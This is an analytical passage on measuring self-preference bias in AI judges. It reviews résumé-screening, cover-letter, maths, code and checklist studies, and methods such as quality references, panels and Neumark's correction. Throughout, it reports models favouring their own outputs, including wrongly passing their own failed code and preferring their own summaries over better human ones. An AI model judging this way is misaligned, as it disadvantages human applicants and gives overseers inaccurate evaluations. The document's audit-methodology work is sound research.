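The best-known hiring experiment that varies the text is by Xu and colleagues. They started with a public collection of résumés from LiveCareer.com, written by job seekers before AI writing tools became common. After removing résumés without summaries, they had 2,245 from 24 occupations. In each one, they replaced only the summary at the top, a short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves, and kept the jobs, education and skills the same.

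Nine models wrote the replacement summaries: three GPT models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.3 70B, and two very small Llama models that the researchers added to see whether size mattered. Each model received the résumé without its summary and had to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. That range covers roughly the middle half of the human summaries by length and was meant to stop models from winning because of length.

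Each model then acted as the judge. It saw two summaries of the same applicant in random order, one it had written and one written by the applicant or another model, with no authors named. Prompted as a résumé screener, it had to choose the stronger candidate on relevance, skills and experience and answer with a single letter.

On the raw gap between selection rates (own summary minus the applicant's), eight of the nine judges favoured their own, by 26 to 98 points. Since a model may simply write better summaries than most applicants, the researchers used a regression to allow for measurable differences between the two texts:

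log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β + weighted differences in measured features

Here p is the probability that the judge picks its own summary. The features include length, tone, pronoun and verb use, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. If two summaries are identical on every feature, the last term disappears and β alone determines p. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, so the odds are e^2.305 ≈ 10 to 1 and p is about 0.91. This gives the published gap of 91 − 9 = 82 percentage points.

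The headline range of 67% to 82% is a gap, and adding 100 to it and halving the result gives the share of the time the larger models chose their own summaries, about 83% to 91%. This gap is often misread. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, write that judges favoured their own résumés "67–82% of the time", and Maryland Today's *AI Used in Hiring Is Biased Toward Itself*, from Xu's university, calls the figures "self-preference rates". Xu and colleagues themselves describe a gap of 98 points as being 98% more likely to pick one's own, but at that gap a judge picks its own summary 99 times for every time it picks the other. Readers may also see a range of 68% to 88%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025).

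### What else changed with the author

The two summaries in each pair described the same applicant but gave the judge different information. One applicant's own summary mentioned a friendly, outgoing attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's replacement listed a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. All of this was in the rest of the résumé, but the judges saw only the summaries. A judge that ignored authorship could reasonably pick the summary with more skills and experience, because it had been instructed to look for those.

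Xu and colleagues ran a further test that helps to show how much this matters. They asked each model to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing any information, and then repeated the judging. The regression coefficients from the two versions convert as follows:

| Judge | New summary: gap | New summary: picks its own | Polished summary: gap | Polished summary: picks its own |
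|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 91% | 49 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 89% | 69 | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 89% | 47 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 86% | 64 | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 84% | 54 | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 83% | 63 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 64% | 26 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 56% | 3 | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | 49% | −6 | 47% |

When the model could no longer choose what to include, about 40% of the gap disappeared for GPT-4o and Qwen, but most of it remained for GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek. The polished version is closer to a name swap because fewer things change besides the wording. Polishing is still meant to improve the text, though, so some of the extra votes may be deserved.

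Models also don't reliably follow instructions to keep the facts. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open-weight models rewrite real résumés to suit job postings and checked each rewritten sentence against the original. Between 37% and 74% of the sentences contained something that the original did not support. Replacing or removing this material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in how well the résumés matched the postings. Tailoring a résumé to a job invites more invention than polishing it does, so these rates may not carry over to polishing. But an auditor who uses rewritten texts should check them for added claims before showing them to a judge.

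The regression can't establish what the remaining gap means, because its features describe how a summary is written and are at best a rough guide to its quality. Controlling for them may also remove some genuine favouritism, if a judge favours its own text because of the style they measure.

For a more direct check, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared 30 pairs of summaries from one of six match-ups, so three people covered each match-up. The researchers could then separate the pairs where people preferred the judge's summary from those where they preferred the rival summary. Suppose a judge picks its own summary in 95% of the first group but picks the rival summary in only 30% of the second. The difference of 65 percentage points measures how much more often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its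 own summary.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries over the applicant's, even in pairs where human readers thought the applicant's was better. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the judges' preference went beyond what human readers would support. However, the tasks differed somewhat, because the human readers could open the full résumé and had to say which summary represented it better, while the judges had only the summaries and had to pick the stronger candidate.

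When models competed with each other, 18 people were too few for a precise estimate. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by an estimated 13 points, with an interval from −22 to 47. The regression estimated that DeepSeek favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama's and by 12 over GPT-4o's, and it found no clear self-preference in the other two judges. GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so DeepSeek's preference for them may partly reflect their quality.

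### Own text or any AI text?

A judge may favor its own summaries over human ones because it prefers AI writing in general, rather than its own in particular. Xu and colleagues had each of their main judges compare its own summaries with the applicants', but did not report how those judges rated another model's summaries against the applicants'. Without that comparison, the study cannot separate the two preferences.

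Suppose DeepSeek had judged the pairs in which GPT-4o's summary was compared with the applicant's. If DeepSeek had picked GPT-4o's summary 88 times in 100, a shared taste could account for 88 of GPT-4o's own 91 picks, leaving only 3 to attribute to self-preference. If DeepSeek had picked it 60 times, 31 would be left. The published figure of 82 is compatible with either result.

Other experiments suggest that AI judges share a strong taste for AI-written text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between human and AI descriptions of the same items, and the models mostly chose the AI ones. The final version of the study used five models as both writers and judges, and the items were products, academic papers and films. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's 21,828 valid choices to see whether judges favoured their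 own descriptions in particular. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Once Žatuchin had allowed for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked AI text, a judge's own descriptions gained only 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would very probably have revealed an advantage of 5 points, but they can't reliably show whether there was one of 2 or 3. Žatuchin declares a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation. The result shows that a large preference over human writing can exist with little or no self-preference. It doesn't prove that the gap of 82 was all shared taste, because the five models date from 2024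 or earlier and the texts were not résumés.

Two further studies found the same general liking for AI text. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges preferred AI summaries to human ones even when other, smaller models had written them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge gave perfect marks for originality, creativity and several other qualities to every AI-written story, whichever model wrote it. This result shows a bias against human writers, which matters in its own right and calls for a different remedy from self-preference. The researchers describe it as self-preference, but the judge gave every model full marks and so showed no special favour to itself.

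### From pairs to shortlists

To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. In each run they entered five applicants twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge picked four finalists from the ten entries. An impartial judge would pick two of each kind on average. They ran this simulation 30 times per occupation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges, and report that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in those such as agriculture.

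The size of that effect depends on how one reads the percentages. If "60% more likely" is a ratio, AI summaries would take about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a gap between shares, like the study's other measures, they would take 3.2. The pool was also artificial, because every AI-written entry came from the judge's own model. As in the pairwise test, an applicant who had used a rival's model might have gained just as much. A better simulation would add summaries from other models to the same pool.

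### Two remedies, and a problem with voting

Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. They first told the judges to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumés. They then used a panel of three in which the original judge voted alongside the two small Llama models.

| Judge | Original gap | With the instruction | With the panel |
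|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The researchers reasoned that judges favour text they recognise as their own, so discouraging recognition should help. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a general preference for AI text. The instruction mentions humans and AI, but not the judge's own work. The judges in Haverals and Martin became much less favourable to text when it was labelled as AI-written, so merely mentioning AI authorship might make a judge more generous to the human applicant. Testing the same instruction on pairs written by two different models, with no human text, would help separate these possibilities.

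The panel's more basic weakness is that its smallest Llama model may have been close to guessing. When it judged its own summaries against the applicants', it picked its own 49% of the time, and the measured features explained almost none of its choices. The other small model showed only a slightly clearer preference.

Suppose both small models vote at random. A quarter of the time they both vote for the judge's summary, and a quarter of the time they both vote against it. In the remaining half they split, and the original judge's vote decides. If that judge picks its own summary with probability p, the panel picks it with probability 1/4 + p/2. This halves any gap, so GPT-4o's would fall from 82 to 41 with no change in any model's bias.

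The real gap fell further, to 30, but random voting can produce that too. If the two small models agreed in about 63% of pairs, the original judge would decide only the other 37%, and the gap would shrink to 37% of 82, or 30. The small models might agree that often simply because both tended to pick the summary that came first. Xu and colleagues don't report the small models' separate votes on these pairs, so this explanation remains possible.

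This kind of noise reduces accuracy as well as bias. If a judge picks the better text 90 times in 100, a panel of that judge and two random voters would pick it only 70 times. A fair test of the remedy would therefore report both accuracy and bias, and would try competent voters from other model families.

### Sizes from 2024

The main judges in the résumé experiment were leading models in 2024, and several generations have since replaced them, so their gaps of 67 to 82 points are best read as historical. An employer cannot infer from them how a current screening model behaves.

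The newer audit by Pagan and colleagues tests later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of those models scored them from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letter, letters by the most favored model scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage was 0.12. This suggests that Xu and colleagues might have found smaller effects if their judges had seen the whole résumé.

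When the judges could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest self-preference, scoring its own letters 0.22 points above its average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none. Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination of writing models, about two of the 25 stronger candidates for a job lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. AI models wrote all the letters in this audit, so it gives no updated figure for how applicants who write their own would fare.

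## Checking that the two texts are equally good

The merits listed on a résumé, such as years of experience, exist before any employer reads it. The merit of a machine-written text lies in the text itself, so measuring it means reading and judging the text. An auditor checking one judge therefore has to rely on another judge, which also has tastes and makes mistakes.

This second judge, the quality reference, must decide which text is better independently of the judge under test. An auditor can use it for subtraction or selection. In subtraction, the reference supplies the deserved rate, which was the 60 in the earlier example of 70 − 60 = 10. Selection keeps only the pairs that the reference rates as equal, where an impartial judge should favour neither author. With either method, mistakes in the reference cause errors in the estimate of bias.

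### Answer keys

For some tasks, the reference can be a list of right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, and programming exercises whose solutions a computer can test. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

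To find out how much of the self-preference was deserved, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They then calculated two figures:

- the deserved share: of the times the judge picked its own answer, how often that answer was the right one;
- the harmful share: of the times its own answer was wrong, how often the judge picked it anyway.

| Judge | Maths: deserved | Maths: harmful | Facts: deserved | Facts: harmful | Code: deserved | Code: harmful |
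|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97% | 86% | 84% | 74% | 85% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 34% | 89% | 73% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 57% | 67% | 48% | 60% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 33% | 33% | 30% | 53% | 44% |

Strong models mostly favoured themselves when they were right. But a model that answers well can get a high deserved share even if it judges badly. If its answer is the right one in 95 of 100 such pairs, it would get a deserved share of 95% by picking itself every time without reading anything. Qwen 2.5 72B came fairly close to this in mathematics, keeping its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. The deserved share also depends on the opponent. On factual questions, Qwen's was 84% on average but only 45% against GPT-4o, which more often had the right answer.

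The harmful share also has weaknesses. Strong models seldom lose to weak ones, so some of these rates are probably based on only a few pairs. Against five of the seven rivals, Qwen's harmful share in mathematics was exactly 100%. A harmful pick may also be an honest mistake, because a model that has solved a problem wrongly might accept the same wrong answer from anyone. Auditors can test this by replacing the judge's own text with another model's text that gives the same wrong answer. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen 2.5 14B's harmful share in mathematics fell from 60% to 27% when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

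Answer keys take almost no effort to use once someone has written them, and they don't depend on any model's preferences. But they only work for tasks with a right answer, which rules out tasks like summarizing a résumé. They also can't rank two correct answers, so an audit based on them discards the pairs where a judge's preferences about style could most affect its choice.

### Human raters

People can compare almost any two texts, but they often disagree. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of 81–82% between people on MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbot answers. People could disagree this often even if each of them misjudged only 10% of pairs. Suppose that one text in each pair really is better and that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong,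 which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong in about 3% of pairs. The gain is smaller if raters make the same mistakes, and voting can't settle a pair on which people have different tastes.

The number of pairs matters as much as the number of raters. If the judge and the raters disagree on 30% of pairs, the standard error of the measured excess is about √(0.30 ÷ n), where n is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs that is 5.5 points, so even an excess of 10 points would be hard to tell from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real excess at the usual 5% significance level, an audit would need roughly:

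| Real excess | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 235 |
| 5 points | 940 |
| 2 points | 5,900 |

These figures apply to one judge and one rival. Xu and colleagues had only 90 human comparisons for each match-up in their résumé study.

Yang and colleagues estimate that a person paid $25 an hour takes two to three minutes to rate one answer. At that rate, having three people compare each of 940 pairs would cost about $2,400 to $3,500, and probably more because each pair contains two texts. For their own study of 2,000 answers, they estimated that human ratings would cost $5,000 to $7,500, and they instead paid $77.81 to use two AI models.

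### Panels of other models

Because of this difference in price, many audits take their quality reference from other models. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this reference a gold judgment and takes it from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Two models answered the same 500 everyday requests, and then both models and the panel compared the answers. Self-preference here is the rate at which a model picks its own answers minus the rate at which the panel picks them.

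| Judge | Rival | Judge picks its own | Panel picks it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 61.0% | 48.6% | +12.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 51.4% | +14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.0% | 45.5% | +4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

In the last two rows, Qwen picked its own answers more often than Llama picked its own, but the panel judged that Qwen's answers deserved even more wins than Qwen gave them. Without the panel's judgments, the raw tally would make Qwen look more biased toward itself than Llama.

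On this measure, larger models were generally fairer, but Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models tended to favor their own answers more when those answers were wrong. The two findings are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong, so this bias has little effect on an average over all pairs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their panel against people on 100 requests for each of three match-ups. The win rates were similar, such as 66% from the panel and 63% from people for one model. But the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the win rates. With 26% disagreement on 100 pairs, the gap between the two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so the check could easily have missed a bias as large as Llama 3.1 70B's whole excess.

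### Keeping only the equal pairs

Yang and colleagues used their two reference models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to select pairs. The models scored each of 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores and treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended the same way of cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

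Each of twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good answers by other models, in both orders, and a pick counted only if the judge made it both times. An impartial judge would score below 50% under this rule, because its two picks would sometimes differ. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how often the same judge picked a designated text in equally good pairs written by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers 74.1% of the time and the designated ones 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answers 19.3% of the time and the designated ones 42.2%, a preference of 22.9 points against its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference.

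Yang and colleagues argue that the baseline also removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it removes them only in part. These tastes average out in the baseline pairs, where either text can be the designated one, but they always help or hurt the same author in the judge's own pairs.

The references are also too imprecise to support a tolerance of 0.25. Their marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, and were within 0.25 of each other for only 48% of answers. If their errors are independent, the average of their marks is typically off by about 0.27, and the difference between two answers' averages is typically off by nearly 0.4. These errors would be smaller if one reference is simply stricter than the other, and larger if they share the same errors.

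This noise can look like self-preference. Suppose one model usually earns a 9 and another usually earns an 8, and in one pair both receive 8.5. The first model's answer was probably marked too low and the second's too high, so the first answer is likely better even though the pair counts as equal. If the first model is the judge, it can pick its own answer for good reason and still look biased. Yang and colleagues got similar results with tolerances from 0 to 0.75, but narrowing the tolerance doesn't make the marks more accurate.

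They also asked three experts to sort 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, concentrating on close cases. The experts and the reference models agreed on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a good part of their disagreement with the models may come from differences among the experts themselves.

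### Checklists

A checklist replaces one overall verdict with many yes-or-no judgments. If a program can check the items, the checklist works like an answer key. Otherwise a person or a model has to judge them, though narrow questions might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by giving twelve models checklists whose correct answers a program had already determined.

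One set of items came from instructions such as "no commas", and another from 5,685 tests that computer programs had to pass. The researchers measured how often the judge marked an item as passed when the text had failed it. They divided the rate for the judge's own texts by the average rate for texts from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On the simple instructions, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but most could have been due to chance. GPT-5's was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, based on only 32 of its own failed items. The effect was much clearer on the programming tests, where GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed (128 of 337), against an average of 1.9% for programs from unrelated families, a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and Qwen3 235B's was 0.8.

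GPT-5 writes good programs, so its few failures may be unusually hard for anyone to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. Within the three harder groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15, so difficulty explains some of the gap, but not most of it. More reasoning effort reduced self-preference in the mathematics experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues, but not on the simple instructions.

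Checklists still produced considerably less self-preference than direct comparison on the same material. When Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better text separately on each of their five qualities and took the majority, self-preference in four strongly biased models also fell, by 31.5% on average.

An auditor who uses a checklist as a quality reference should have a program, a person or an outside model apply it, never the judge under test. The choice of items also matters, because two texts can satisfy the same items and still differ in something the list omits.

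### What a faulty reference does to the estimate

The panel used by Chen, Wang and colleagues agreed with people on 74% of pairs, which gives a rough idea of how often such a panel is wrong. If people misjudge 10% of pairs, the panel misjudges 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of pairs, which matches the observed 74% agreement.

Now take a judge that picks its own text in 70% of pairs, when the reference prefers that text in 60%. The apparent bias is 10 points. Whether that is right depends on two error rates. Let a be the share of pairs with a worse own text in which the reference wrongly prefers it, and b the share of pairs with a better own text in which the reference wrongly rejects it. If r is the reference's figure, then

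truly deserved rate = (r − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

| Mistakes made by the reference | a | b | Truly deserved rate | Real bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60% | +10 |
| 20% in both directions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 66.7% | +3.3 |
| Leans towards the judge's family | 0.2 | 0 | 50% | +20 |
| Leans towards the rival's family | 0 | 0.2 | 75% | −5 |

The same two observed numbers fit a judge with a strong bias, a judge with hardly any, and a judge that underrates itself.

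The second row is the most surprising, because the reference there favours neither side. Its random mistakes move its figure towards 50%. If the judge is a good writer, this understates how often its texts deserve to win, so its justified preference for them looks like bias. If the judge is a weak writer, the figure is too high and can hide real bias. For example, if a judge's texts deserve to win 30% of the time, a reference that errs in 20% of pairs will give a figure of 38%. A judge that picks its own text 40% of the time will then look almost impartial, although its real excess is 10 points.

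### Panels whose members make the same mistakes

Adding more models to a panel would solve much of this problem if their mistakes were unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two models' mistakes (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical) averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

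effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The full panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best single member on 71.8%.

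Some of these questions are ambiguous, so an answer counted as a mistake may just be a minority reading. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same material.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Mistakes were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, whose combined votes provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

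Pombal and colleagues found that judges share mistakes. They took checklist items that every model's text had failed, so the right answer was always "no". If judges made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on these items no more than chance predicts. The judges agreed more than that, which means they were wrongly passing the same items.

Shared biases are the more serious danger for an audit of self-preference. If every model on the panel overrates a certain polished style, and the judge writes in that style, the panel will score the style as quality, and the audit will subtract it from the judge's measured self-preference. Earlier experiments found that AI judges share a strong preference for AI-written text. A panel of models therefore can't show whether a judge is fair to human writers, because the panel probably has the same bias.

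### Panels that include the judge's relatives

Suppose a judge's texts deserve to win 60% of the time and the judge picks them 70% of the time. Two of the three panel members are unrelated to the judge and give the correct 60%, but the third belongs to the judge's family, shares its bias and gives 70%. The panel's average is then 63.3%, so the measured bias drops from 10 percentage points to 6.7 because a third of the favouritism has been counted as quality. A panel member from the rival's family would instead exaggerate the bias.

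Pombal and colleagues measured this effect in a medical test without an answer key. They had 48,562 checklist items written by people, and a panel of five models from five families decided by majority vote which items an answer satisfied. They then repeated the analysis without the judge's own family on the panel.

| Judge | Self-preference ratio, full panel | Without the judge's family |
|---|---|---|
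| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

GPT-oss-120B looked perfectly impartial when compared with the full panel, but it was one of the five voters. Measured against the other four, it was 26% more likely to pass a failed item in its own answers than in other families' answers. The other judges' ratios changed less, so it is hard to predict how much including a judge's own vote will distort its result.

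Both panel studies described above have a related weakness. Each used a Gemini model as a reference and tested Gemma models, and Google makes both. This happened even though Chen, Wang and colleagues deliberately chose panel members of different types from the models they tested, and Yang and colleagues state that they excluded the references' families. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, Gemma's real self-preference is larger than the published figures.

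Related models can also be hard to recognise by name. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's work. Some models favoured captions from other models in their family as well as their own, which the researchers suspect is due to reused components and overlapping training data. An auditor should therefore check whether a panel's members share components or training data, as well as a brand.

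Leaving out known relatives is easy, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all models share. To adjust for those, an auditor can have people rate a random sample of a few hundred pairs, estimate the error rates a and b from it, and use the formula to correct the panel's figure for the rest. The auditor has to do this separately for each judge and rival, because a panel may be unbiased for one pair of authors but not for another.

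## When the judge is more certain about one text than the other

Even a perfect quality reference can only make two sets of texts equally good on average. The judge's ratings may still scatter more widely for one author than for the other. Heckman warned of this problem in hiring audits, first raising it with Peter Siegelman in 1993. A further version arises only with AI judges, because a model tends to be least reliable on questions it got wrong itself.

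### Equal averages, unequal spread

Suppose an unbiased judge passes every text it rates above a fixed bar, and an auditor has matched the texts on measured quality. The ratings will still vary around the matched level, because some texts have merits or faults the auditor didn't measure, and because the judge misreads some of them. Suppose this variation is normally distributed with a mean of zero, both for the judge's own texts and for a stranger's. The judge is more certain about its own texts, so their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.5 for the stranger's.

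| Pass rate | Bar one unit above the matched level | Bar one unit below it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own texts (spread 1) | 16% | 84% |
| Stranger's texts (spread 1.5) | 25% | 75% |

With the strict bar, one of the judge's own texts passes only if its rating is at least one standard deviation above average, so 16% pass. Ratings of the stranger's texts are spread 1.5 times as widely, which puts the same bar only 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 standard deviations above average, so 25% pass. With the lenient bar, the wider spread means more of the stranger's texts fall below the bar. The same impartial judge therefore looks biased against its own texts under the strict bar and towards them under the lenient one.

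Heckman used the same two spreads to show how the ratio of hiring rates changes with the quality of the matched applicants, which audits rarely reported. He applied the argument to in-person audits in three cities. In Chicago, only the white tester got the job in 19 of 197 audits, and only the Black tester in 9. In Washington, the counts were 46 and 14 out of 241, but in Denver they were 7 and 12 out of 145. Heckman argued that the quality level the researchers chose could produce such a pattern without any discrimination.

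The argument shows only what could have happened. Neumark points out in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) that nobody knows which group's unseen qualities vary more, or whether the testers were strong or weak compared with real applicants. Without knowing both, we can't tell even the direction of the error.

In a 2010 draft of the same paper, Neumark also discusses Heckman's warning that matching on only some qualities can make a comparison less fair. Suppose model A writes more accurately, model B writes more clearly, and their texts are equally good overall. An auditor who matches texts on accuracy but ignores clarity will usually pair A's text with a better one from B, so random pairs would be fairer. It is safer to match on overall quality, or on everything that contributes to it.

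### Which kinds of verdict are affected

A forced choice between two equally good texts avoids the problem of unequal spread. If the judge's errors on the two texts are independent and follow a normal curve, then

P(picks own text) = Φ((own merit − other merit) ÷ √(own spread² + other spread²))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ(0) is 50%. When the two texts have equal merit, the numerator is zero, so the judge picks its own text half the time, whatever the two spreads are.

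A shortlist works more like a cut-off score. Suppose the judge must pick 10 texts from 100, half its own and half a stranger's, with the spreads above. The cut-off then falls about 1.6 units above the average, and the shortlist will contain about three of the judge's own texts and seven of the stranger's. The effect is smaller when the judge can pick a larger share of the texts. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the judge took four of ten entries, which puts the cut-off near the middle, so these spreads would shift only about a tenth of a place on the shortlist.

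Average marks are also safe, because the average of many marks doesn't depend on how widely they scatter, unless many of them hit the top or bottom of the scale. Employers reveal only whether they called an applicant, but an AI judge can often give a mark before anyone applies a cut-off, so an auditor who records the marks can avoid the objection.

### Neumark's correction

Some systems return only a pass or a fail. An auditor who tests them at a single level of quality can't tell whether a gap in pass rates reflects bias or a difference in the spread of ratings. Neumark solves this by deliberately varying quality. A given improvement in quality changes a group's pass rate less when that group's ratings are more widely scattered, so the auditor can infer the relative spread by comparing how fast the two groups' pass rates rise with quality.

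Take the same judge, but let it add a third of a unit to every text of its own:

| Pass rate | Texts one unit below the bar | Texts one unit above it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own texts | 25% | 91% |
| Stranger's texts | 25% | 75% |

An auditor who tested only the weaker texts would find perfect equality. With both levels, the calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each pass rate into standard deviations from the bar. This gives −0.67 and +1.33 for the judge's own texts, and −0.67 and +0.67 for the stranger's.
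2. Compare the two rises, which are 2.00 and 1.33. Their ratio is 1.5, so the stranger's ratings scatter 1.5 times as widely.
3. Multiply the stranger's figures by 1.5 to put both authors on one scale. They become −1 and +1, and the judge's own figures exceed them by 0.33 at both levels. That is the bias.

The correction requires an extra assumption, that the same improvement in quality raises the judge's opinion equally whoever wrote the text. In hiring, this means a certificate must improve an employer's opinion of a Black applicant as much as of a white one. Neumark also assumes that employers apply a threshold and that the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution. If the résumés vary in several ways, researchers can partly check the main assumption, because if the groups differed only in the spread of their unseen qualities, the effect of every qualification would be smaller by the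 same proportion for the group with the wider spread.

Neumark applied the method to the data of Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which better credentials had helped Black applicants less than white applicants. That could mean that employers' ratings of Black applicants varied more. Neumark estimated that the spread of these ratings was 1.15 to 1.37 times the spread for white applicants. A wider spread helps a group when callback rates are low. After he removed this advantage, the penalty for a Black name grew from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6.

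This result is much less certain than the original one. The standard error rose from less than one point to about four, and chance could account for the whole difference in spread. The correction also needs large differences in quality. If we used only the callback rates for the stronger and weaker résumés, the three steps above would give a ratio of spreads of more than 3, because Black applicants' callback rate was just half a point higher with the stronger résumés (6.7% versus 6.2%). Neumark got a steadier estimate by using many résumé features at once.

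Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), repeated the exercise for the ten studies that had suitable data, out of more than 80 since 2000. The housing results held up. In the labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance because the method is imprecise rather than because there was no discrimination.

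For an AI judge, an auditor can produce the steps in quality by damaging texts from each author in the same way, such as by adding one factual error, then two, or deleting a necessary step. The auditor can easily collect thousands of verdicts, so precision is less of an obstacle than in hiring. The assumption of equal worth is harder to defend. If a judge overlooks errors in its own texts, those texts' pass rate will fall less when the auditor adds errors, and the auditor will mistake this leniency for wide spread. Using several kinds of damage helps to expose leniency towards one kind of fault, but leniency towards all of them would be indistinguishable from spread.

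### Questions the judge got wrong itself

A judge's certainty also depends on the question. A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be favouring itself or just misjudging the answer.

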